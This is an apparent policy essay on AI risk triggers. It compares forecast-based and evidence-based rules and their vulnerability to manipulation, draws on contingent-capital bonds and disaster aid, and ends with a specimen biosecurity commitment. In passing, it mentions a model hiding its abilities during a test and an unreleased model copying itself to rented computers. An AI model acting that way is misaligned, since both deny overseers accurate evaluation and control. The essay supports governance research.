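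Real signals won't be independent, because forecasters read test results. In the extreme case, the forecast fires every time the test does, and sometimes when the test doesn't. Combining the two then adds nothing, because the "both" rule performs exactly like the test alone (70 percent of dangers caught, 5 percent false alarms) and the "either" rule exactly like the forecast alone (80 and 20 percent).

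Agreement between the two signals is also weaker evidence of danger when one depends on the other. If danger is present in one period out of ten, two independent signals that both fire put its probability at 86 percent. If the forecasters' alarm always follows from whatever set off the test, the probability is 61 percent, the same as for the test alone. A regulator who treats the two as separate confirmations will be overconfident. It is worse to make the same mistake when neither signal fires and treat them as separate evidence of safety. If a model hides its ability during a test, or a developer withholds a result, both signals can fail to fire for the same reason.

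### What each rule does to manipulation

The table shows what is left of each rule after someone takes complete control of one signal and leaves the other alone.

| What the manipulator does | Both required | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the forecast silent | Never fires | Works like the test alone |
| Keeps the test silent | Never fires | Works like the forecast alone |
| Makes the forecast fire | Works like the test alone | Always fires |
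| Makes the test fire | Works like the forecast alone | Always fires |

If a trigger requires both the forecast and the evidence, someone can prevent it from firing by corrupting one signal but must corrupt both to force it to fire. The reverse is true if either signal is enough to fire the trigger.

Adding a forecast to a sound test can make the trigger easier to defeat. Suppose an outside team runs a test that the developer can't influence. If the rule also requires a high forecast, the developer can try to influence the forecasters instead, and they can lower their estimates with almost no consequences for themselves. A low forecast would then stop the trigger from firing, whatever the test found.

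"Either suffices" is therefore the better rule against a developer that wants to keep the trigger from firing, and "both required" is better against a competitor, campaigner or hostile government that wants to force a stop. For most AI triggers, the developer is the greater worry because it has the most money at stake and controls access to the model. The balance changes when the action is drastic and the government ordering it might misuse it.

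A third signal allows a compromise. Suppose a second outside team runs its own test, as good as the first, and the trigger fires when any two of the three signals do. If all three err independently, this catches 83 percent of dangers with about 2 percent false alarms. Nobody can control the trigger through one signal, but silencing one lowers detection to between 49 and 56 percent, depending on which, and forcing one to fire raises false alarms to between 10 and 24 percent. Two tests of the same model will share many of their errors, though, so the real figures would be worse. The trigger is also usually slow, since it often has to wait for a test.

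### Cheap steps first

Each of these two rules triggers a single action. A *staged* design has several actions, each triggered by the kind of signal that suits it. A forecast triggers steps that impose little burden and are easy to reverse, such as more frequent testing, access for outside testers, and work on a safeguard that may never be needed. More burdensome steps, such as holding back a model, are triggered by evidence.

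With the same invented signals, the forecast gives nine months' notice and the safeguard takes six months to build. Out of 100 dangers:

| Signals that fire | Number of dangers | State of the safeguard when danger arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast and test | 56 | Built, and the test result requires its use |
| Forecast only | 24 | Built, but nothing requires its use |
| Test only | 14 | Not built, so the developer has to hold the model back |
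| Neither | 6 | Not built |

The test must be able to start the costly stage even if the forecast trigger never fired. Otherwise the design reverts to "both required", and the 14 dangers in the third row get no response. The second row also shows a smaller weakness. If the safeguard costs little to run once it exists, the commitment can require the developer to switch it on.

Suppose preparation costs $100 million each time and holding back a model costs $4 billion. Over 1,000 periods with 100 dangers, the staged design would trigger preparation 260 times based on the forecast and hold back the model 115 times based on the test, for a total of $486 billion. A rule that held the model back whenever either signal fired would do so 310 times, at a cost of $1,240 billion. The staged design costs about 40 percent as much and still has the safeguard ready for 80 dangers. However, it does not provide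 an early stop, so it is inadequate if the only adequate response is to stop nine months ahead.

Staging also makes the forecast harder to corrupt, because less depends on it. A forecaster whose shares would lose $1 million in a pause needed a $400 million payment scale to keep her forecast within five percentage points of what she believed. If preparation costs a fortieth as much as a pause, her loss is about $25,000 and the necessary scale falls to $10 million. That scale is too small if she thinks ahead, because a first stage that brings in outside testers makes a pause more likely. If it raises the chance of a pause by ten percentage points, her expected loss is $125,000 and the scale has to be $50 million.

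Another advantage is that the forecast can be scored. A warning starts preparation without stopping development, so everyone eventually finds out whether the model passed the test. This works only if the forecast is about an ability, such as passing a laboratory trial, and not about a catastrophe that the preparation might prevent.

The costly stage need not be a complete stop. In 2026 IFP, an American policy institute, proposed thresholds for particular research activities that are likely to pose severe risks. It was responding to a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for the means to "pace" automated AI research. A company that exceeded a threshold would have incentives to move computing power and staff from that activity to serving customers, building applications, safety research or defences. That costs the company less than leaving its chips idle, so it has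 less reason to fight the trigger. IFP leaves the choice of thresholds to later analysis.

### Letting the forecast shift the burden of proof

In another variant, a high forecast restricts the developer immediately, and evidence lifts the restriction. The forecast replaces the rule "release unless someone shows danger" with the "cannot rule out" rule that Anthropic applied in 2025, so it doesn't have to establish that the model is dangerous.

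Shifting the burden of proof to the developer removes much of the reward for not testing. A developer that avoids a worrying experiment can carry on under an ordinary evidence trigger, but it stays restricted once the burden has shifted. The developer is then tempted to produce a reassuring result, for example by testing half-heartedly, so an outsider has to run the test that lifts the restriction.

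One clean test is not enough to lift the restriction, at least with signals as good as those in the example. The probability of danger starts at 10 percent and rises to 31 percent when the forecast fires. A clean test lowers it only to 12 percent, so a rule that lifts the restriction at that point would release some models that are riskier than the average model was at the start. A second clean test lowers it to 4 percent if its errors are independent of the first test's.

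As with any "cannot rule out" rule, the restriction may never end if no test can exclude the danger. The developer therefore needs another way to lift it, such as showing that its safeguards would hold even if the model were dangerous.

### Bank bonds that need two signals

Bankers and economists have argued over combined triggers since the 2008 financial crisis. A bank in trouble needs new capital, but its shareholders resist raising it and may prefer to wait for a government rescue. In the Squam Lake Working Group's *An Expedited Resolution Mechanism for Distressed Financial Firms* (2009), fifteen academics proposed a bond that turns into shares in a crisis, which would reduce the bank's debt at the expense of its investors rather than the public. The bond would convert only if regulators declared a systemic crisis and the bank had broken a condition in the contract, such as a minimum ratio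 of capital to risk-adjusted assets.

The group had a reason for requiring each condition. If the bank's own losses were enough to trigger conversion, managers would have less to fear from debt, because it would turn into equity whenever the bank did badly. A declaration alone would force sound banks to convert along with weak ones, and regulators would come under enormous political pressure over whether to make it. The group considered replacing the declaration with an objective economic measure, but thought the data were too imprecise, arrived too late and were revised too often.

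In *Contingent Capital with a Dual Price Trigger*, McDonald (2011) worried that regulators anxious about confidence would put off declaring a crisis until it was too late. He replaced both conditions with market prices. In his example, a bank's shares and an index of financial shares both start at 100. A $1,000 bond converts into 20 of the bank's shares if the share price falls below $50 and the index falls below 90. Because both must fall, a bank that does badly while the rest of the industry prospers can still go bankrupt.

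McDonald's analysis of manipulation fits the rule for designs that require both triggers. Suppose the bank's shares have dropped to $20, the index is barely above 90 and the bond is days from repayment. The bondholder receives $1,000 if the index stays above 90, but shares worth only $400 if it doesn't. He therefore only has to keep the index up for a few days, without influencing the share price. McDonald thought this would be difficult with a broad index, and suggested using an average over several days as a further protection, though averaging can delay conversion.

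A bondholder might want to force conversion instead. With the index already low and the shares at $51, he could sell enough shares to push the price to $49, receive 20 shares, and hold $1,020 worth when the price recovers. McDonald's remedy changes the payoff and keeps the signal the same. If the bond converts into 19 shares, the manipulation loses money unless the true share price is above $52.63. The equivalent for AI is to reduce what anyone gains from setting off the trigger falsely, for example by not letting a competitor take over the paused developer's customers.

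The bonds that banks sold in the first years relied mostly on accounting ratios. The 2011 revision of *On the Design of Contingent Capital with Market Trigger* (Sundaresan and Wang, 2010) lists the objections to these. The ratios of many troubled banks had given no warning before the crisis, and managers can manipulate them, as Lehman Brothers did with short-term deals that temporarily took debt off its books. Leaving the decision to regulators invites political pressure and a fear of false alarms. Credit Suisse combined the two in an "either suffices" rule for a bond of February 2011, which would convert if the bank's capital ratio fell to 7 percent or if the Swiss regulator decided that it should. In March 2023, Swiss authorities used their discretion to write off about 16 billion francs of later Credit Suisse bonds while the bank's last reported ratio was still about twice the automatic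 threshold, and investors went to court over the decision.

Market prices are faster, but a trigger based on them can be circular. McDonald gives the example of a bank with assets of $96, senior debt of $80, one share, and a $10 bond that converts into one new share when the share price falls to $7. If investors expect no conversion, the share is worth 96 − 80 − 10 = $6, which is low enough to force conversion. If they expect conversion, two shares divide the remaining $16 and each is worth $8, which is too high to allow it. No price is therefore consistent with the rule. Sundaresan and Wang argued that the only solution is a conversion that transfers no value between shareholders and bondholders, which would also prevent it from punishing reckless managers. Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019), in *On Equilibrium When Contingent Capital Has a Market Trigger*, found an error in the published version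 of that proof and showed that a unique price can also exist when conversion favours the bondholders at the shareholders' expense, so punishment may still be possible.

A market forecast of an AI catastrophe can have the same defect. Suppose the risk is 12 percent if development continues and 4 percent after a pause, and a forecast of 10 percent or more triggers a pause. If traders expect no pause, they will set the price at 12 percent, which triggers one, but if they expect a pause, they will set the price at 4 percent, which is too low to trigger it. Asking traders to forecast the risk *if development continues* avoids this contradiction but brings back the scoring problem from the section on manipulating forecasts.

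The comparison with AI has limits. Banks publish accounts on a schedule and their shares trade all day, but no market prices a model's ability to help a terrorist. A bond converts automatically under its contract, whereas somebody has to make a developer stop training. The bonds that Sundaresan and Wang describe also had single triggers or left some discretion to the regulator. The double trigger remained a proposal, so the debate helps identify possible design problems, but there is no record of how such a trigger performs.

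### Disaster aid released by a forecast

Humanitarian agencies have more practice with staged triggers. Under *forecast-based financing*, which Red Cross and Red Crescent societies developed in the 2010s, an agency agrees in advance on a forecast, a threshold, a list of actions and their funding. When the forecast passes the threshold, the agency acts without waiting for the flood or storm. Some plans have two stages. An early, less reliable forecast triggers preparations, and a later, more reliable one triggers the release of aid. If the later forecast no longer shows a disaster, the agency ends the operation under a stop rule and loses only what it spent on preparations.

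The United Nations used the same approach in Bangladesh in July 2020. A ten-day flood forecast passed the first threshold on 4 July, and aid agencies got ready. A five-day forecast passed the second on 11 July, the UN released about $5 million, and the predicted flood followed.

Agencies call a false alarm *acting in vain*, and they plan for it. They can test a proposed threshold against past forecasts and floods to see how often it would have led them to act unnecessarily. If it would have triggered action ten times and floods followed six of those times, they would have acted in vain four times. They then choose actions that are acceptable even if they prove unnecessary that often. For example, handing out water containers wastes little even if people turn out not to need them that month.

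Nobody can run that check for AI catastrophes, and the record is short for the abilities that come before them. AI abilities can also be concealed in a way that a river's level can't, and developers may profit from a missed warning, which people downstream seldom do. The practice of choosing a first action that is tolerable even if it proves unnecessary does carry over to AI.

### A limit that moves with the evidence

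*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a rule that, unlike the triggers discussed so far, does not depend on firing at a single right moment. An *adaptive speed limit* caps how far a company may have scaled up a technology at each date. The regulator sets the cap using what it has learned so far, both from use of the technology and from the passage of time. The company can do as it likes below the cap, but the penalty for exceeding it is prohibitive.

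The regulator sets the cap at the speed it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technology is either good and worth 10 a year to society, or bad and does 12 a year of harm. It can't be withdrawn once launched. The example covers two years, and everybody learns which kind it is after the first. If the chance that it is good is 60 percent, launching now is worth 2 × (6 − 4.8) = 2.4. Waiting a year and launching only if the technology proves good is worth 6. The regulator would wait, so the cap is zero for the first year.

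Now suppose the company bears only half of any harm. Launching now is then worth 7.2 to the company and waiting is worth 6, so it would launch if the cap didn't stop it. But the company may know more than the regulator. With these payoffs, the company prefers to launch immediately if it thinks the chance that the technology is good is above about 55 percent, while society should want an immediate launch only above about 71 percent. So whenever this company chooses to hold back, society would want it to hold back too. The regulator therefore only has to stop the company from going too fast and can let it decide when to go slower.

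Koh and Sanguanmoo prove a general version of this. The speed limit gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever extra information the company has and however much more willing it is to take risks. If the company knows nothing extra, no rule can beat the regulator's own best plan, and in every other case the limit does at least as well as that plan. They also prove that when the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator never has reason to replace along the way. This property matters for a commitment that has to survive several governments.

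The drawback of this guarantee is that society would lose by waiting if the company in the example privately knew that the chance of a good technology was 90 percent. The regulator accepts the loss because it can't tell that company from one that is bluffing.

The theorems also assume a single company, so no rival can overtake it while it waits. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, and its interests differ from society's only in that it feels the harms less or the gains more. They further assume that scaling up is irreversible, and that the regulator can see how far the company has scaled up and enforce the cap. The company may keep private information but can't falsify what the regulator sees, so the model doesn't cover a developer that sabotages the regulator's tests. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to monitor them.

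A moving limit should still be a less attractive target for manipulation than a trigger. When a trigger is set at 10 percent, moving a forecast from 10 to 9.9 percent can be worth $4 billion. If the same nudge only changes next quarter's cap slightly, it is worth much less. This is an argument for limits that change gradually, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will. In the example, the cap jumps from allowing nothing to allowing everything after a year. Like the AI Futures Project's risk ceiling, the limit also still requires someone to estimate the probability of danger.

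Committing a fixed share of computing power to safety research requires no test, forecast or trigger, so the only way to manipulate it is to pass off ordinary research as safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power between making models more capable, making them safer and serving customers. Starting from the AI Futures Project's 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, Gan finds that moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the risk to 51 percent, while customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. Committing to constant shares before anyone knows how productive safety research will be makes the outcome only slightly worse, unless the safety work also makes models more capable. These figures depend on assumed risks, and a 51 percent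 chance of catastrophe is still high.

### Preparing without a trigger

Governments could also carry out the cheap first stage now, whatever the forecasts are. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, can block action. Ranking risks by likelihood also has problems. Britain's national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have an estimated likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. An influenza pandemic topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not account for a virus that people without symptoms could spread.

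The alternative method starts with the abilities a government would need. For example, if an unreleased model copied itself to rented computers, who would notice, which agency would be in charge, and what law would let it order a shutdown? Answering these questions doesn't require a probability. The method uses deliberately varied scenarios in four classes (biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and concentration of power). For each scenario, raters judge whether each government ability applies, whether the government could use it in time, whether anything could replace it, how well it would work, and what harm it would do to others.

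In a pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, the abilities to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule tested. If that result held up, a government could start building both before it had decided how much risk to accept. However, the team rated only 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice, and treats the ranking as tentative. The ratings are also expert judgments, so an agency that wants a larger budget could skew them much as a forecaster can skew a probability, though less money would depend on the ratings.

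Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, make a similar case for building the power to regulate before it is clear that regulation is needed. They propose that governments gather information from developers, protect whistleblowers, share findings with allies, write legal definitions that officials can update quickly, test models before release and publish security standards for model weights. They expect the burden on companies to be negligible and the cost to fall on taxpayers. That seems right for whistleblower protection but less clearly so for mandatory testing. As an example of the public cost, IFP's list of 23 preparatory measures includes at least $84 million a year for the US government's AI testing centre, about 2 percent of the $4 billion pause in the examples above.

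Winter and Bullock go further and argue that almost any measure that even marginally improves the odds is worth taking. Sarma and colleagues warn against this reasoning, because people can defend any amount of precautionary spending by pointing to a possible catastrophe. Some preparation will also turn out to be for the wrong crisis. And preparation doesn't restrain anyone, because a government with excellent testers and flexible powers still has to decide when to use them. If it hasn't set a condition in advance, developers will lobby over that decision when the stakes are highest.

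Sarma and colleagues would sort policies by the kind of signal that suits them. Safety and security measures should respond to capabilities that models have demonstrated, and should do so before release, since a model that can help design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Policies on jobs and retraining should respond to observed effects such as displacement and falling wages. Support for research and infrastructure should continue regardless of either signal, because stopping and starting with each new forecast is expensive. This sorting is compatible with the staged design because Sarma and colleagues still rely on forecasts for two decisions. They say that governments have to build the means of responding in advance, and that safety policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines.

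They are also wary of automatic tripwires. AI has passed professional examinations and one supposedly difficult benchmark after another, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They conclude that indicators are better for organising regular reassessment than for committing to a response. The history is accurate, but governments had attached no binding consequences to those milestones, so it is weak evidence of what happens when they do. Their better argument is that nobody can foresee the context in which a threshold will be crossed, which is a reason to give every commitment a judge, a way out and an expiry date.

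### A specimen commitment

The following commitment applies these ideas to Karnofsky's example, a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. All its numbers are invented.

> 1. *Coverage.* The commitment covers every model the developer has trained, including models that only its employees use.
> 2. *Forecast.* Each month, fifteen forecasters with no financial interest in AI companies estimate the chance that one of the developer's models will exceed the threshold in clause 3 within twelve months. The forecast is their median estimate.
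> 3. *Evidence.* A public institute gives 200 novices the developer's most capable model, without its safeguards, and eight weeks to complete a harmless laboratory task as hard as making the weapon. Another 200 work without the model. A trial exceeds the threshold if more than 10 percent of the first group succeed and their success rate is at least twice the second group's. The institute repeats the trial every six months.
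> 4. *Judge.* A three-member board, independent of the developer, announces within five working days whether the forecast or a trial result has passed a threshold. It can't change the thresholds.
> 5. *Prepare.* If the forecast reaches 20 percent, the developer gives outside testers access within 14 days, registers its own tests in advance, and builds both safeguards (protection against misuse and against theft) within six months. The institute starts a trial every three months.
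> 6. *Prove.* If the forecast reaches 50 percent, the developer releases no new model until that model has stayed below the threshold in a trial or both safeguards are working.
> 7. *Restrict.* If a trial exceeds the threshold, whatever the forecast, the developer withdraws the model and isolates its weights until both safeguards are working. If the developer blocks a trial for 60 days, the board treats the threshold as passed.
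> 8. *Appeal.* The developer may pay for a second team to repeat the trial. The restriction stays in force during the appeal. If the results conflict, a third team's trial decides.
> 9. *Release.* Clause 7 stops applying when outside attackers have failed for 30 days to get dangerous advice from the model and inspectors have confirmed the security of its weights, or when two further trials by different teams have both stayed below the threshold.
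> 10. *Expiry.* Clauses 5 and 6 stop applying once the forecast has stayed below half the relevant threshold for three months. The board reviews any restriction under clause 7 every six months and publishes its reasons for keeping it. The commitment lapses after three years unless the parties renew it.

With 200 novices, chance is unlikely to change the result unless the true success rate is close to 10 percent. If the model's true success rate is 6 percent, more than 10 percent of the novices will succeed in only about one in a hundred trials. If the true rate is 15 percent, the result will fail to exceed 10 percent in about three in a hundred.

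A developer that wants to keep the trigger from firing gains little by influencing the forecasters, because clause 7 doesn't depend on them. It would have to corrupt a trial it doesn't run, and blocking the trial counts against it. A competitor that wants to force a restriction would have to corrupt the first trial, and the result would then have to survive the appeal. The second and third trials together take at least 16 weeks, so one corrupted result could keep a model that doesn't warrant restriction off the market for that long. The drafters accept that risk because a trigger that fails to fire when it should would be worse here. For an action that couldn't be undone, they might reasonably require two trials before it begins.

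In a good case, the forecast reaches 20 percent nine months before a dangerous model exists, the developer finishes both safeguards three months early, and a later trial only confirms that they have to stay on. In a bad case, the forecasters miss the danger and the institute is still testing twice a year. If a model finished training the day after a trial started, the next trial would start six months later and its result would take another two months. During those eight months, employees could use the model, the developer could sell it, and a thief could copy it from servers that nobody had been told to secure.
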